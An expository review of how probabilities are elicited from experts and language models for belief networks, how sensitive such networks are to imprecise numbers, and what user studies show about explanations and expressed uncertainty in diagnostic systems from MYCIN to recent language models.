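The best-documented attempt to collect a very large number of probabilities from experts took place at the Netherlands Cancer Institute. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues, 2013, reissued from 1999) describes a network for choosing treatments for cancer of the oesophagus. Two cancer specialists helped to draw its graph in two-hour interviews every two or three weeks over about two years. The complete network needs almost 3,000 probabilities. The team began with a part that estimates how far the cancer has spread, which has 40 variables and needs about 1,000 probabilities.

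The cancer is rare in the Netherlands, so the hospital's records were too few to supply the numbers, and a thorough search of the literature produced hardly anything usable. That left the two specialists, who had little experience of putting their knowledge into numbers. The team spent more than a year, on and off, trying three established methods with them:

- **A plain numerical scale.** The specialists marked their answers on a horizontal line labelled 0, 0.5 and 1. They found that the line gave them little to go on, and had trouble with the mathematical notation of the questions. Because they marked several answers on the same line, they also tended to space the marks in a visually pleasing way.
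- **Frequencies.** The team asked them to imagine a hundred patients with certain characteristics and say how many would have another. With such a rare disease, they found it nearly impossible to picture a hundred similar patients.
- **Lotteries.** In this method, the expert chooses between a bet on the event and a bet with a known chance of winning. The interviewer changes the known chance until the expert has no preference, and that chance is the expert's probability. The specialists often found the bets hard to conceive because they involved rare or unethical situations. Each answer also took so long that thousands of them were out of the question.

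The team then designed a method of its own. Each question is a short text, such as how likely it is that a tumour of a given shape, less than 5 centimetres long, has grown into a certain layer of the oesophageal wall but no further. Next to it is a vertical scale with both numbers and words. To place the words, the researchers ran studies in which people listed the expressions they commonly used, ranked them and compared them in pairs. This produced seven expressions, translated here from Dutch:

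| Expression | Approximate position on the scale |
|---|---|
| Certain | 100% |
| Probable | 85% |
| Expected | 75% |
| Fifty-fifty | 50% |
| Uncertain | 25% |
| Improbable | 15% |
| Impossible | 0% |

The interviewers presented all the questions about one distribution together. They advised the specialists to answer the easiest first and divide the remaining probability among the others. They said rough answers would do, because a later analysis would identify the numbers that mattered most and the team would refine those.

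With this method, the specialists gave 150 to 200 probabilities an hour, or one every 18 to 24 seconds. Nathwani had needed about ten seconds for each probability in Pathfinder IV. Collecting all of the roughly 1,000 probabilities took two months, with one two-hour interview every two weeks. The method shifted most of the work to the interviewers, who spent about ten hours preparing for each interview.

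It was useful for the scale to show both words and numbers because the specialists switched between them. When they were unsure of a probability, they tended to think in words, and the scale helped them find a position. The numbers prevented a misunderstanding, because cancer doctors avoid the word "impossible" with patients and say "improbable" when they mean 5 per cent or less, which a scale with words alone would have recorded as 15 per cent.

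The specialists also invented a shortcut that let them give a whole probability distribution in one remark. After judging how deeply small tumours of one shape grow, they said that patients with ulcerating tumours of the same size were "10 per cent worse off". The team took this to mean that a tenth of the patients at each depth would move to the next depth. For example, if the probabilities of the four depths are 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.10 for the first shape, they become 0.18, 0.29, 0.39 and 0.14 for ulcerating tumours.

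van der Gaag and colleagues tested the network on 155 patients whose cancer stage was on record. It gave the highest probability to the recorded stage, one of six possible, in 94 of them, or 61 per cent. It did worst on the most advanced stage and misclassified about 70 per cent of those patients. Without them, it was right in 68 per cent of cases. The team knew that the records were biased and incomplete, and gave no figure for how well doctors would do with the same test results, so the 61 per cent is hard to judge.

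The study is good evidence that two busy specialists can supply a thousand probabilities in a reasonable time, but weaker evidence that the new scale was the reason. The specialists had practised with the older methods for a year and, as van der Gaag and colleagues point out, found the task less daunting by then. They had also heard that rough answers were good enough.

### How much noise a network tolerates

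Researchers can test whether experts' rough answers are good enough. Pradhan, Henrion and colleagues ran a large set of experiments for *The sensitivity of belief networks to imprecise probabilities* (1996), adding noise to the probabilities in networks for diagnosing liver and bile diseases. Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues describe the noise experiments and try to explain the results in *Why is diagnosis using belief networks insensitive to imprecision in probabilities?* (2013), a reissue of a 1996 paper.

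They used three networks with 42, 146 and 245 variables, covering two, three and four diseases, and added noise to one kind of number at a time: the priors of the diseases, the links (the probability that a disease produces a finding) or the base rates. They added the noise to the base-10 logarithm of the odds, with a standard deviation of 1, 2 or 3. With a standard deviation of 1, a typical error multiplies or divides the odds by ten, so a probability of 0.8 might become 0.98 or 0.29. With a standard deviation of 3, the typical factor is a thousand, and most probabilities end up close to 0 or 1.

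The experiment had 273 networks, consisting of the three originals and ten random versions for each combination of network, kind of number and noise level. The researchers generated test patients from the full knowledge base and revealed the findings in five stages, from the patient's first complaints to biopsy results. A network's score was the average probability it assigned to the true status of a disease, present or absent.

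Without noise, the networks gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.73 when a disease was present and 0.97 when it was absent. Noise lowered these scores, but Henrion and colleagues describe the losses as surprisingly small for such large errors. Errors in the links lowered the scores most, while errors in the base rates and priors lowered them sharply only at the highest noise level. In their other experiments, Pradhan and colleagues found that reducing four levels of severity to "present" and "absent" had no significant effect, and that scores fell modestly when patients had diseases that the network did not include.

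Random errors in the links made the networks miss diseases because they weaken evidence on average. For example, a finding with a base rate of 0.01 and a link of 0.5 has a likelihood ratio of about 50. If noise changes the link to 0.01 half the time and 0.99 the other half, the ratio becomes 2 or 99. Averaging the logarithms of these two ratios gives a typical ratio of only 14. Errors in the base rates had the opposite effect and caused false alarms.

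### Why the average looks so good

One reason the losses were small, according to Henrion and colleagues, is that with plenty of evidence most diagnoses have a probability close to 0 or 1, where even a large change in the odds barely changes the probability. When all the findings were available, the average probability assigned to the true diagnosis was 0.978.

The other reason is how they kept score. Suppose the true probability of a disease is 0.7. A system that always outputs 0.7 assigns the correct answer an average probability of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. A second system outputs 1 half the time and 0.4 the other half, at random. Its outputs also average 0.7, so it scores 0.58 too.

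A doctor would not regard these systems as equal, because the second gives the disease a probability of 1 in half the cases and a low probability in the other half, on the same evidence. The squared penalty that Lindley discussed distinguishes them, averaging 0.21 for the steady system and 0.30 for the erratic one. Henrion and colleagues acknowledge that their score can reward a network for departing from the correct probabilities, but they still infer that if noise does not harm the diagnosis, it will not harm decisions either. This does not follow when diagnosis is measured by their score, because a doctor who treats whenever the probability is above 0.5 would treat every patient under the first system and only half of them under the second.

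Kipersztok and Wang (2001), in *Another look at sensitivity of Bayesian networks to imprecise probabilities*, criticise the average for similar reasons and suggest checking whether noise changes the order of the most probable causes. They also consider the results reliable only when the noise leaves most probabilities near their original values, which Henrion and colleagues themselves say requires a standard deviation of 0.5 or less. In preliminary tests on three networks for diagnosing aircraft faults, they found that some of the networks were more sensitive than researchers had believed.

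According to *A Sensitivity Analysis of Pathfinder* (2013), a reissue of a 1991 paper, replacing the expert's probabilities in the Pathfinder network with random ones left the system almost unable to tell diseases apart. The follow-up added noise to the expert's numbers in seven ways and ran 300 test cases for each. The researchers concluded that the numbers are crucial, at least in Pathfinder, and that experts are needed to provide them. They added the noise to the probabilities instead of the log-odds, which can greatly distort the odds of rare findings. An error of 0.05 can turn a probability of 0.001 into 0.051, which multiplies the odds by more than 50.

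### When a small error changes the conclusion

The apple network contains a case in which one slightly different number reverses the answer. The weather records made it almost certain, with a probability of 0.95, that the region had suffered cold stress, but nobody had reported any. The expert judged that such silence had a probability of 0.025 if there had been cold stress and 0.95 if there had not. The prior odds of 19 to 1 fall to

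19 × 0.025/0.95 = 0.5

which is a probability of 0.33. If the expert had said 0.1 instead of 0.025, the odds would be 2 and the probability 0.67. A change of 0.075 in one judgment therefore moves the conclusion by 0.33, from "probably not" to "probably".

Henrion explains that this happens because two strong pieces of evidence contradict each other. When they almost cancel, the conclusion lies near the middle of the probability scale, where it is most sensitive. If people had reported cold stress, the same change in the expert's judgment would have moved the probability only from 0.9973 to 0.9971.

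The change also amounts to a factor of about four in the odds, so it is larger than it looks on the ordinary probability scale. On the logarithmic scale used in the liver experiments it is 0.6, which is less than the lowest noise level tested there. The liver networks tolerated larger errors because their scores were averages over thousands of patients, most of whose findings pointed the same way, not because the networks were better built. The apple example is a single case chosen for its conflicting evidence.

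In predictions from cause to effect, by contrast, an error in the probability of a cause always shrinks on its way to the effect. Late pruning raises the probability of late growth from 0.1 to 0.8 if the other causes are absent, so an error of 0.1 in the probability of late pruning changes the prediction by 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.1) = 0.07. Each further link in the chain reduces the error again. But a prediction, unlike a diagnosis with ample evidence, seldom gets close enough to 0 or 1 for the error to vanish. This may be why Henrion and colleagues suspect that predictive networks are more sensitive on average than diagnostic ones.

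Rough numbers are usually adequate if many findings bear on each conclusion and tend to agree. Similarly, rounding MYCIN's certainty factors seldom changed its choice of drugs. Rough numbers are risky for near-certain relationships, conflicting evidence and decisions close to a threshold. Neither the noise experiments nor the MYCIN test covered errors that consistently go in one direction, and the noise experiments also assumed that the graph is mostly right.

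The Dutch team's plan to collect rough numbers first and then refine the influential ones fits these findings. It spares the specialists from refining a thousand judgments when perhaps a few dozen can change a treatment.

### Language models as a source of probabilities

Experts are scarce and tire of answering questions about probabilities, so researchers have begun to use language models, which can answer thousands. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) tested how accurate the models' answers are. They asked eleven models 400 questions about statistics the researchers had calculated from survey and health data, such as the percentage of people in a country with an extreme personality score.

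Accuracy depended mainly on the model. The median error was about 23 per cent of the true value for Claude Opus 4.5 and 16 to 21 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, but about 90 per cent for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Giving the models more time to reason did not consistently improve accuracy. On questions from an American health survey, where the median true value was 40 per cent, the models' median answer was 18 per cent. The noise experiments left out this kind of consistent bias.

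The models' ranges were also far too narrow. Hobor and colleagues asked for ranges that would contain the true value 95 per cent of the time, but they did so only 9 to 44 per cent of the time. The researchers could largely correct this by checking some answers against known values, measuring how far the ranges fell short and widening the rest accordingly. A builder needs some reliable data from the field in question to do the same.

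In *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*, Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025) had language models fill in the probability tables of 80 published belief networks from fields such as medicine, engineering and business. Given the graph and a description of each variable, most models came closer to the published probabilities than a table that treats all outcomes as equally likely. Asking about each outcome separately usually worked better than asking for a whole distribution. Using the probabilities that the model assigns to its next word worked worse than using random numbers.

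Beating a table with no information is a low standard, and the published probabilities may themselves be wrong. The networks are also public, so the models may have seen them in training. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Nafar and colleagues' more useful result is a way to combine a model's answers with data. They treat each answer as if it came from a number of imaginary cases. Suppose the model gives an outcome a probability of 0.2, the builder counts this as ten cases, and the outcome occurs in three of four real cases. The combined estimate is (10 × 0.2 + 3)/(10 + 4) ≈ 0.36. As real cases accumulate, they outweigh the model's answer.

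Tables built from GPT-4o's answers and only three sampled cases were closer to the published tables than those built from 30 cases alone. With 10,000 cases, using only the data worked best. In a separate test on nine classification problems, adding the model's answers to ten real cases raised the average score from 0.63 to 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding them to all the data raised it by only 0.01, which was not statistically significant. The model's answers alone could be badly misleading. On a set of voting records, they scored 0.24, while random guessing scored 0.52.

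Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, studied a related use in regression, which predicts a quantity such as a house price by adding up weighted features. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for a likely value of each weight and used the answers as a starting point for learning from small samples. In a planned test on 18 further problems, this helped on six and hurt on four.

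Much of the error came from the models describing the effect of each feature by itself, whereas a regression weight should reflect the feature's effect with the other features held fixed. A house with more rooms usually costs more, but partly because it is larger, so the weight for rooms should be lower if the regression already includes floor area. The people who set EMYCIN's rule strengths too high in the machine experiment may have made the same mistake.

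The average of 20 answers from a model was no more accurate than a single answer. Errors were strongly correlated, at 0.92 to 0.99, across repeated answers, differently worded questions and even the two companies' models. Treating the answers as independent opinions produces false confidence, just as MYCIN's formula does when it treats three news reports of one interview as separate evidence. Zou and Liu got safer results by letting the data determine how much to trust the model.

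Rahul and Chowdhury (2026), in *Human-AI Construction of Bayesian Networks for Operational Decision Support*, imitate a panel of experts. They have a language model answer as several people with different backgrounds, then drop the most extreme answers and average the rest. They used this method to fill in the 99 numbers of a Bayesian network about customers' willingness to consult a doctor of Ayurveda, the traditional Indian system of medicine. Dropping extreme answers removes stray errors but leaves any that the whole panel shares.

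Their program then generates artificial customers from the completed network and re-estimates the tables from them, which cannot add knowledge because the artificial customers come from the same numbers. The study concludes, among other things, that social norms influence customers much more than confidence in their own abilities does. This conclusion follows from the language model's answers, and only data from real customers could confirm it.

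## User studies of explanations and stated uncertainty

The user of an expert system has to decide whether to act on its conclusions. Critics of using probability in these systems held that users could not follow probabilistic reasoning. Builders took the complaint seriously because they believed that physicians would reject a program that could not explain its conclusions.

### What physicians asked for

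Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, checked this belief with a questionnaire answered by 146 physicians. Of these, 85 had registered for a Stanford course on medical computing. The other 61 were among 149 Stanford faculty and local physicians who received the form but had not registered for the course. Nearly half of the 146 had never used a computer. All the respondents rated 15 statements about what a consultation program should be able to do, from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). The table gives eight of the statements.

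| The program should… | Average rating |
|---|---|
| explain its diagnoses and treatment decisions to physicians | 1.42 |
| be available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| show an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| improve the cost efficiency of tests and therapies | 0.85 |
| simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 |
| never make an error in planning treatment | −0.25 |
| never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
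| become the standard for acceptable medical practice | −0.80 |

Explanation ranked first of the 15, and physicians agreed about it more closely than about any of the others. They were much less interested in a program that imitates their reasoning, which weakens the objection to using probability on the grounds that people do not reason that way.

The survey's statements about accuracy described a program that never makes mistakes. A physician who knows that human consultants make mistakes could reject that standard and still want a program to be right as often as possible, so the responses don't show that physicians valued explanation above accuracy. Teach and Shortliffe conclude that physicians will reject a program that gives dogmatic advice, however accurate it is. That conclusion remains a guess, because nobody in the survey had to choose between an accurate program without explanations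 and a less accurate one with them.

The sample is another limitation. Teach and Shortliffe saw no reason to expect markedly different results from a national survey, although a footnote in their paper warns against generalising with certainty. Half of the people on the course filled in the form again afterwards. Their demands had risen on average from 0.44 to 0.72 and stayed in much the same order, so learning about computers had not made explanation seem less important to them.

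The survey also left open what a good explanation should achieve. It could help users follow the steps from the evidence to the conclusion, trust the conclusion, or make better decisions than they would without the program. An explanation can achieve one of these without the others. A fluent explanation can make people trust a wrong answer, and someone who follows every step may find a mistake and trust the program less.

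### How MYCIN answered WHY and HOW

MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging aid. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* reports that Shortliffe added a command to display the Lisp code of the rule behind the program's current question. The group then realised that an English version would partly justify the question to a physician. Randall Davis developed this into the WHY command and added a HOW command.

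*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) describes how MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands work. MYCIN reasons backward, so it asks a question only when a rule needs the answer, and it tries a rule only to reach a goal. The program records these goals and rules in a tree. WHY moves up the tree from the current question to the goal it serves, and HOW moves down to the evidence for a statement. The rules are easy to translate into English because they use only 60 kinds of component, each with its own template.

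In one consultation, MYCIN displays a question about whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. If the physician types WHY, the program prints an explanation that the answer will help determine the organism's category. It lists the facts already established, that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen. It then prints the rest of the rule: if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of gut bacteria. Typing WHY again shows the next goal up, the organism's identity. Typing HOW and the number of a listed fact shows the rule that established it or a reminder that the physician supplied it.

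These answers let a physician follow the steps, but they do little to explain the numbers. When a user asks how MYCIN knows that an organism is *E. coli*, the program lists three rules with the cumulative certainty after each: 0.47, 0.55 and 0.74. To find out how much the last rule contributed, the user would have to know the combining formula and run it backward:

(0.74 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55) = 0.42

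That rule has a factor of 0.9, so doubts about its premise presumably cut its effect by more than half. The answer includes neither the 0.9 nor the doubts. In the same consultation, MYCIN lists eight possible identities, starting with *E. coli* at 0.74 and *Bacteroides* at 0.7. The eight factors add up to 2.51, which would confuse anyone who read them as probabilities.

Elsaesser (2013), in *Explanation of Probabilistic Inference for Decision Support Systems*, a reissue of a 1987 paper, makes the stronger complaint that explanations like MYCIN's printed rules encourage users to ignore the prior. Suppose a screening test detects 90 per cent of drug users. Most people, like the physician in Henrion's syphilis example, ignore how rare drug use is and conclude that an employee who tests positive has a 0.9 probability of being a drug user. A printed MYCIN rule, in which evidence leads to a conclusion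 "(0.8)", has the same form as this mistaken inference.

MYCIN also could not explain why a rule was true. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey notes that its explanations consist entirely of rules and goals. This was a serious handicap in teaching, because a student who asks why a finding suggests a disease wants to know the mechanism that connects them. The problem was in the knowledge base, so a different uncertainty formalism would not have fixed it.

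### Adding up the evidence like a ledger

Defenders of probability replied that a program could explain a probability by showing how much each finding contributed to it. Henrion suggests listing the logarithm of each finding's likelihood ratio, known as its evidence weight, and adding up the weights. He credits this method to the statistician David Spiegelhalter, who worked with physicians in Glasgow on GLADYS, a diagnostic program that used such weights. GLADYS dealt with dyspepsia, a term that *Evaluation of a statistical diagnostic system (GLADYS)* (Knill-Jones, Crean and colleagues, 1988) uses for any non-acute symptoms of the stomach and gut.

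The following ledger uses invented numbers for a patient who may have a stomach ulcer. One in five such patients has an ulcer, so the prior odds are 1 to 4.

| Entry | Ratio | Weight (base-10 logarithm) |
|---|---|---|
| Prior odds | 0.25 | −0.60 |
| Pain wakes the patient at night | 4 | +0.60 |
| Food relieves the pain | 2.5 | +0.40 |
| No tenderness where an ulcer would hurt | 0.2 | −0.70 |
| Total | 0.5 | −0.30 |

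Odds of 0.5 are a probability of one third. The user can see that the absence of tenderness was the most influential finding. Crossing it out leaves a total of 0.40, which is odds of 2.5 and a probability of 0.71. A physician who doubts the examination can therefore see immediately how much the probability depends on that finding.

The equivalent certainty factors for the three findings are 0.75, 0.6 and −0.8. MYCIN's formula combines them into 0.5, which is not their sum. The positive result may also suggest that the patient probably has an ulcer, when the probability is only one third. The ledger avoids this by starting with the prior.

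A ledger is only as accurate as its independence assumptions, and it doesn't show when it has counted related findings twice. It also works badly when two causes compete to explain an effect. In the burglar alarm example, the neighbours' calls have a weight of 1.2 if Holmes knows there was no earthquake, but only 0.6 if he knows there was one. News of an earthquake has no weight by itself, but counts about 0.6 against a burglary once the neighbours have called. A single column of figures cannot show how one finding changes the weight of another, so a belief network needs explanations that refer to its structure.

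### Keeping the reasons instead of a number

Paul Cohen's group at the University of Massachusetts thought builders should not reduce uncertainty to one number. *Theory of Endorsements and Reasoning with Uncertainty* (Cohen, Davis and colleagues, 1987) compares doing so to ranking animals by nastiness. Sharks and vipers rank near the top and koalas at the bottom, but someone who has to handle the animals needs to know what makes each one nasty.

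A certainty value of 0.40 looks the same whether the finding comes from a reliable test or from a patient's vague memory. An alternative is to attach endorsements to a conclusion, which are explicit reasons to believe or disbelieve it. A conclusion may be doubtful because the evidence is wrong, irrelevant or insufficient, or because a rule rests on an assumption that does not hold. "As far as I know, you're healthy" is more useful than "I'm pretty sure you're healthy" because it tells the patient that the doubt comes from the limits of the speaker's knowledge.

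The reasons can also guide what the program does next. A patient's chest pain may come from angina, caused by heart disease, or from a spasm of the oesophagus. A physician investigates angina first and can give three reasons. Angina is more dangerous, direct evidence of a spasm is hard to obtain, and proving a spasm would not rule out angina in a patient at risk of heart disease. The probabilities of the two conditions would not be enough to explain this plan.

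Decision theory can represent much of the same reasoning, because it can include danger in the value of the outcomes and count the difficulty of a test against running it. A system could then show users these reasons along with the calculation. Endorsements supply reasons, but a program that uses them to choose between two diagnoses must still decide whether three weak reasons outweigh one strong one. That difficulty led MYCIN's team to reject verbal categories.

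Cohen, Shafer and Shenoy (1987), in *Modifiable Combining Functions*, propose a compromise that keeps numbers but lets the expert inspect and change each one. Their example judges whether a patient's history fits angina from two things, an episode of typical pain and the presence of risk factors. The expert gives a degree of belief for the four clear-cut cases: 1.0 with both, 0.95 with the episode alone, 0.25 with the risk factors alone and 0 with neither. The program fills in the uncertain cases by averaging. If the episode has a probability of 0.5 and the risk factors 0.75, and the two are independent, the result is

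0.375 × 1.0 + 0.125 × 0.95 + 0.375 × 0.25 + 0.125 × 0 = 0.59

This is the calculation that did so well in the tuning simulations at McDonnell Douglas. But suppose the expert thinks the answer in this case should be 0.75. With a formula alone, the engineer can tell the expert that the judgment is wrong, change one of the four starting numbers, or change the formula. Either change would alter many other answers that the expert had accepted. Cohen and colleagues store the results in a table, so the engineer can correct that one entry.

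A table lets anyone trace a conclusion to a particular judgment, but it grows quickly. Nine levels for each of two pieces of evidence make 81 entries, and a third piece makes 729. Correcting an entry also hides why the formula and the expert disagreed. Cohen and colleagues suspect the formula gives too low a figure here because people with risk factors are more likely to have episodes of angina, which violates the independence assumption. If so, other entries are also wrong, and the engineer will find them only if the expert happens to check them. Cohen and colleagues offer the scheme as a convenience for knowledge engineers and do not claim it is a correct theory of evidence.

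### Testing explanations on users

Elsaesser wrote a program that explains Bayesian updating in words. It has eleven phrases for probabilities, from "highly improbable" to "almost certain", and ten for changes in probability, from "a great deal less likely" to "a great deal more likely". It puts them into a sentence that gives the starting belief, how expected the evidence was, and the new belief. The intended users were toxicologists at the US Environmental Protection Agency, who have to judge whether new chemicals cause cancer. A consultant had warned that the agency's decision makers would "never use" a Bayesian system because they did not understand the probabilities. The toxicologists Elsaesser interviewed found the explanations acceptable, but he calls such testimony the weakest test of acceptability.

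He therefore ran an experiment with two groups of about 50 technical staff at the MITRE Corporation, a research organisation. Everyone received the same seven problems, similar to the drug test, and chose which of five ranges contained the correct probability. For one group, the text of each problem included an explanation from the program. Most people who had no explanation ignored the prior and chose the wrong range, while the answers of those who had one shifted noticeably towards the correct range.

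The shift is weaker evidence of understanding than it seems, because the explanation ends by stating the new probability in words. Someone who reads that a conclusion is "highly probable" can choose the top range without following any of the reasoning. The experiment does show that people did not dismiss an answer that contradicted their intuition, which is useful for a decision aid. To test whether they had understood, Elsaesser would have needed to give them a new problem without an explanation. He also recorded only the ranges they chose, so the results don't show whether the explanations made people more confident or slowed them down. He accepts that the experiment addresses the main question only indirectly.

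Suermondt and Cooper (2022), in *An Evaluation of Explanations of Probabilistic Inference*, first published in 1992, tested explanations in a more realistic setting. Their program, INSITE, explains the conclusions of belief networks, and the study used a network for problems during anaesthesia. One group used the network with explanations and a control group used it without them. The group with explanations made more accurate diagnoses, felt more confident about them and found the results clearer. They were also more critical of the network.

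That last result shows that understanding a network is different from trusting it. A builder who measured success by users' ratings of the network would have concluded that the explanations had failed, even though users were making better diagnoses. The result also suggests that the explanations helped users see where the network might be wrong, which a physician responsible for the patient needs to know.

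People still have trouble with belief networks. *Comparing Verbal, Visual and Combined Explanations* (2025) uses a fictitious skin condition that a beach or a sunscreen can cause. The condition can make skin peel, and so can a genetic mutation. If a patient's skin is peeling, learning that the patient has the mutation should therefore make the condition seem less likely, even though the mutation has no effect on the condition. People often find this pattern difficult, and the certainty factor rules for burglary and earthquake failed on it too. A belief network handles it correctly, but users still have to be convinced that the answer is right.

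### What probability words mean to people

Explanations in words rely on the user interpreting the words as the program uses them. *How much more probable is "much more probable"?* (Elsaesser and Henrion, 2013), a reissue of a 1980s paper, summarises earlier research which found that people largely agree on the order of phrases such as "probable" and "almost certain" but attach somewhat different numbers to them. The numbers also depend on the context, as with the Dutch cancer specialists' use of "improbable" with patients.

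Elsaesser and Henrion studied phrases for changes in probability. They gave 19 MITRE staff 40 pairs of numbers each, such as a fall from 5 to 1 per cent, and asked which of four phrases described the change best. They compared three ideas of what people might be responding to:

- **The ratio of the probabilities.** A rise from 1 to 5 per cent multiplies the probability by 5, and a rise from 91 to 95 per cent multiplies it by only 1.04.
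- **The ratio of the odds.** The first rise multiplies the odds by 5.2 and the second by 1.9.
- **The difference.** Both rises are 4 percentage points.

The difference fitted the 747 usable answers best. People said "a little more likely" for a rise of up to about 9 points, "somewhat" up to about 18, "quite a bit" up to about 32, and "a great deal" above that. A program using these boundaries would choose the same phrase as the person in 72 per cent of cases. Random choice would match in 25 per cent, because the direction of the change leaves only four of the eight phrases. However, Elsaesser and Henrion calculated the 72 per cent from the same answers they had used to set the boundaries, so a new group would probably agree less often.

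By this standard, some of the wording in Elsaesser's earlier program was poor. In one of its explanations, the probability that a chemical causes cancer rises from "not quite an even chance" to "highly probable", an increase of at least 37 points. The explanation described this as "somewhat more likely", but most of the MITRE staff would have said "a great deal".

This result also creates a problem for evidence weights, which measure the ratio of the odds. A finding with a likelihood ratio of 5 always has a weight of 0.7. If the prior is 50 per cent, the finding raises the probability to 83 per cent, and people would call the disease a great deal more likely. If the prior is 1 per cent, it raises the probability to 4.8 per cent, and they would call the disease a little more likely. That phrase poorly describes an almost fivefold increase in the risk of a deadly disease. Elsaesser and Henrion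 tested no probabilities below 1 per cent or above 99 per cent, where this problem is worst. They recommend that a program give the numbers to any user who wants them.

### How people respond to a language model's doubts

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested how people's decisions change when a language model expresses uncertainty in ordinary sentences. They asked 404 people medical questions and gave some of them a fictitious search engine that used a language model. When its answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people had less confidence in the system and agreed with it less often, and their own answers were more accurate. Accuracy seems to have improved because people accepted fewer of the system's wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects, which were not statistically significant.

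Lower trust helped here, but only because the model tended to express doubt when its answers were wrong. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and a person working alone gets half right. The model expresses doubt about 40 answers, so the person works those out alone and accepts the other 60. If 24 of the model's 30 wrong answers are among the 40, the person ends up with 54 correct answers from the model and 20 of their own. That total of 74 is better than the 70 they would get by accepting every answer. If the model's doubts are random, the expected total is 42 + 20 = 62, which is worse than accepting every answer.

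Steyvers and colleagues (2025) measured how well people can judge which of a model's answers are right. Participants read the model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, along with its explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. They overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, participants gave estimates closer to the model's own and became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

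The effect of length is a reason for caution about the physicians' first demand. A MYCIN explanation reproduced the rules behind its conclusion, so a physician who read it carefully could find a bad rule. A language model can write a persuasive explanation for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one, and a survey of user satisfaction would not distinguish the two.
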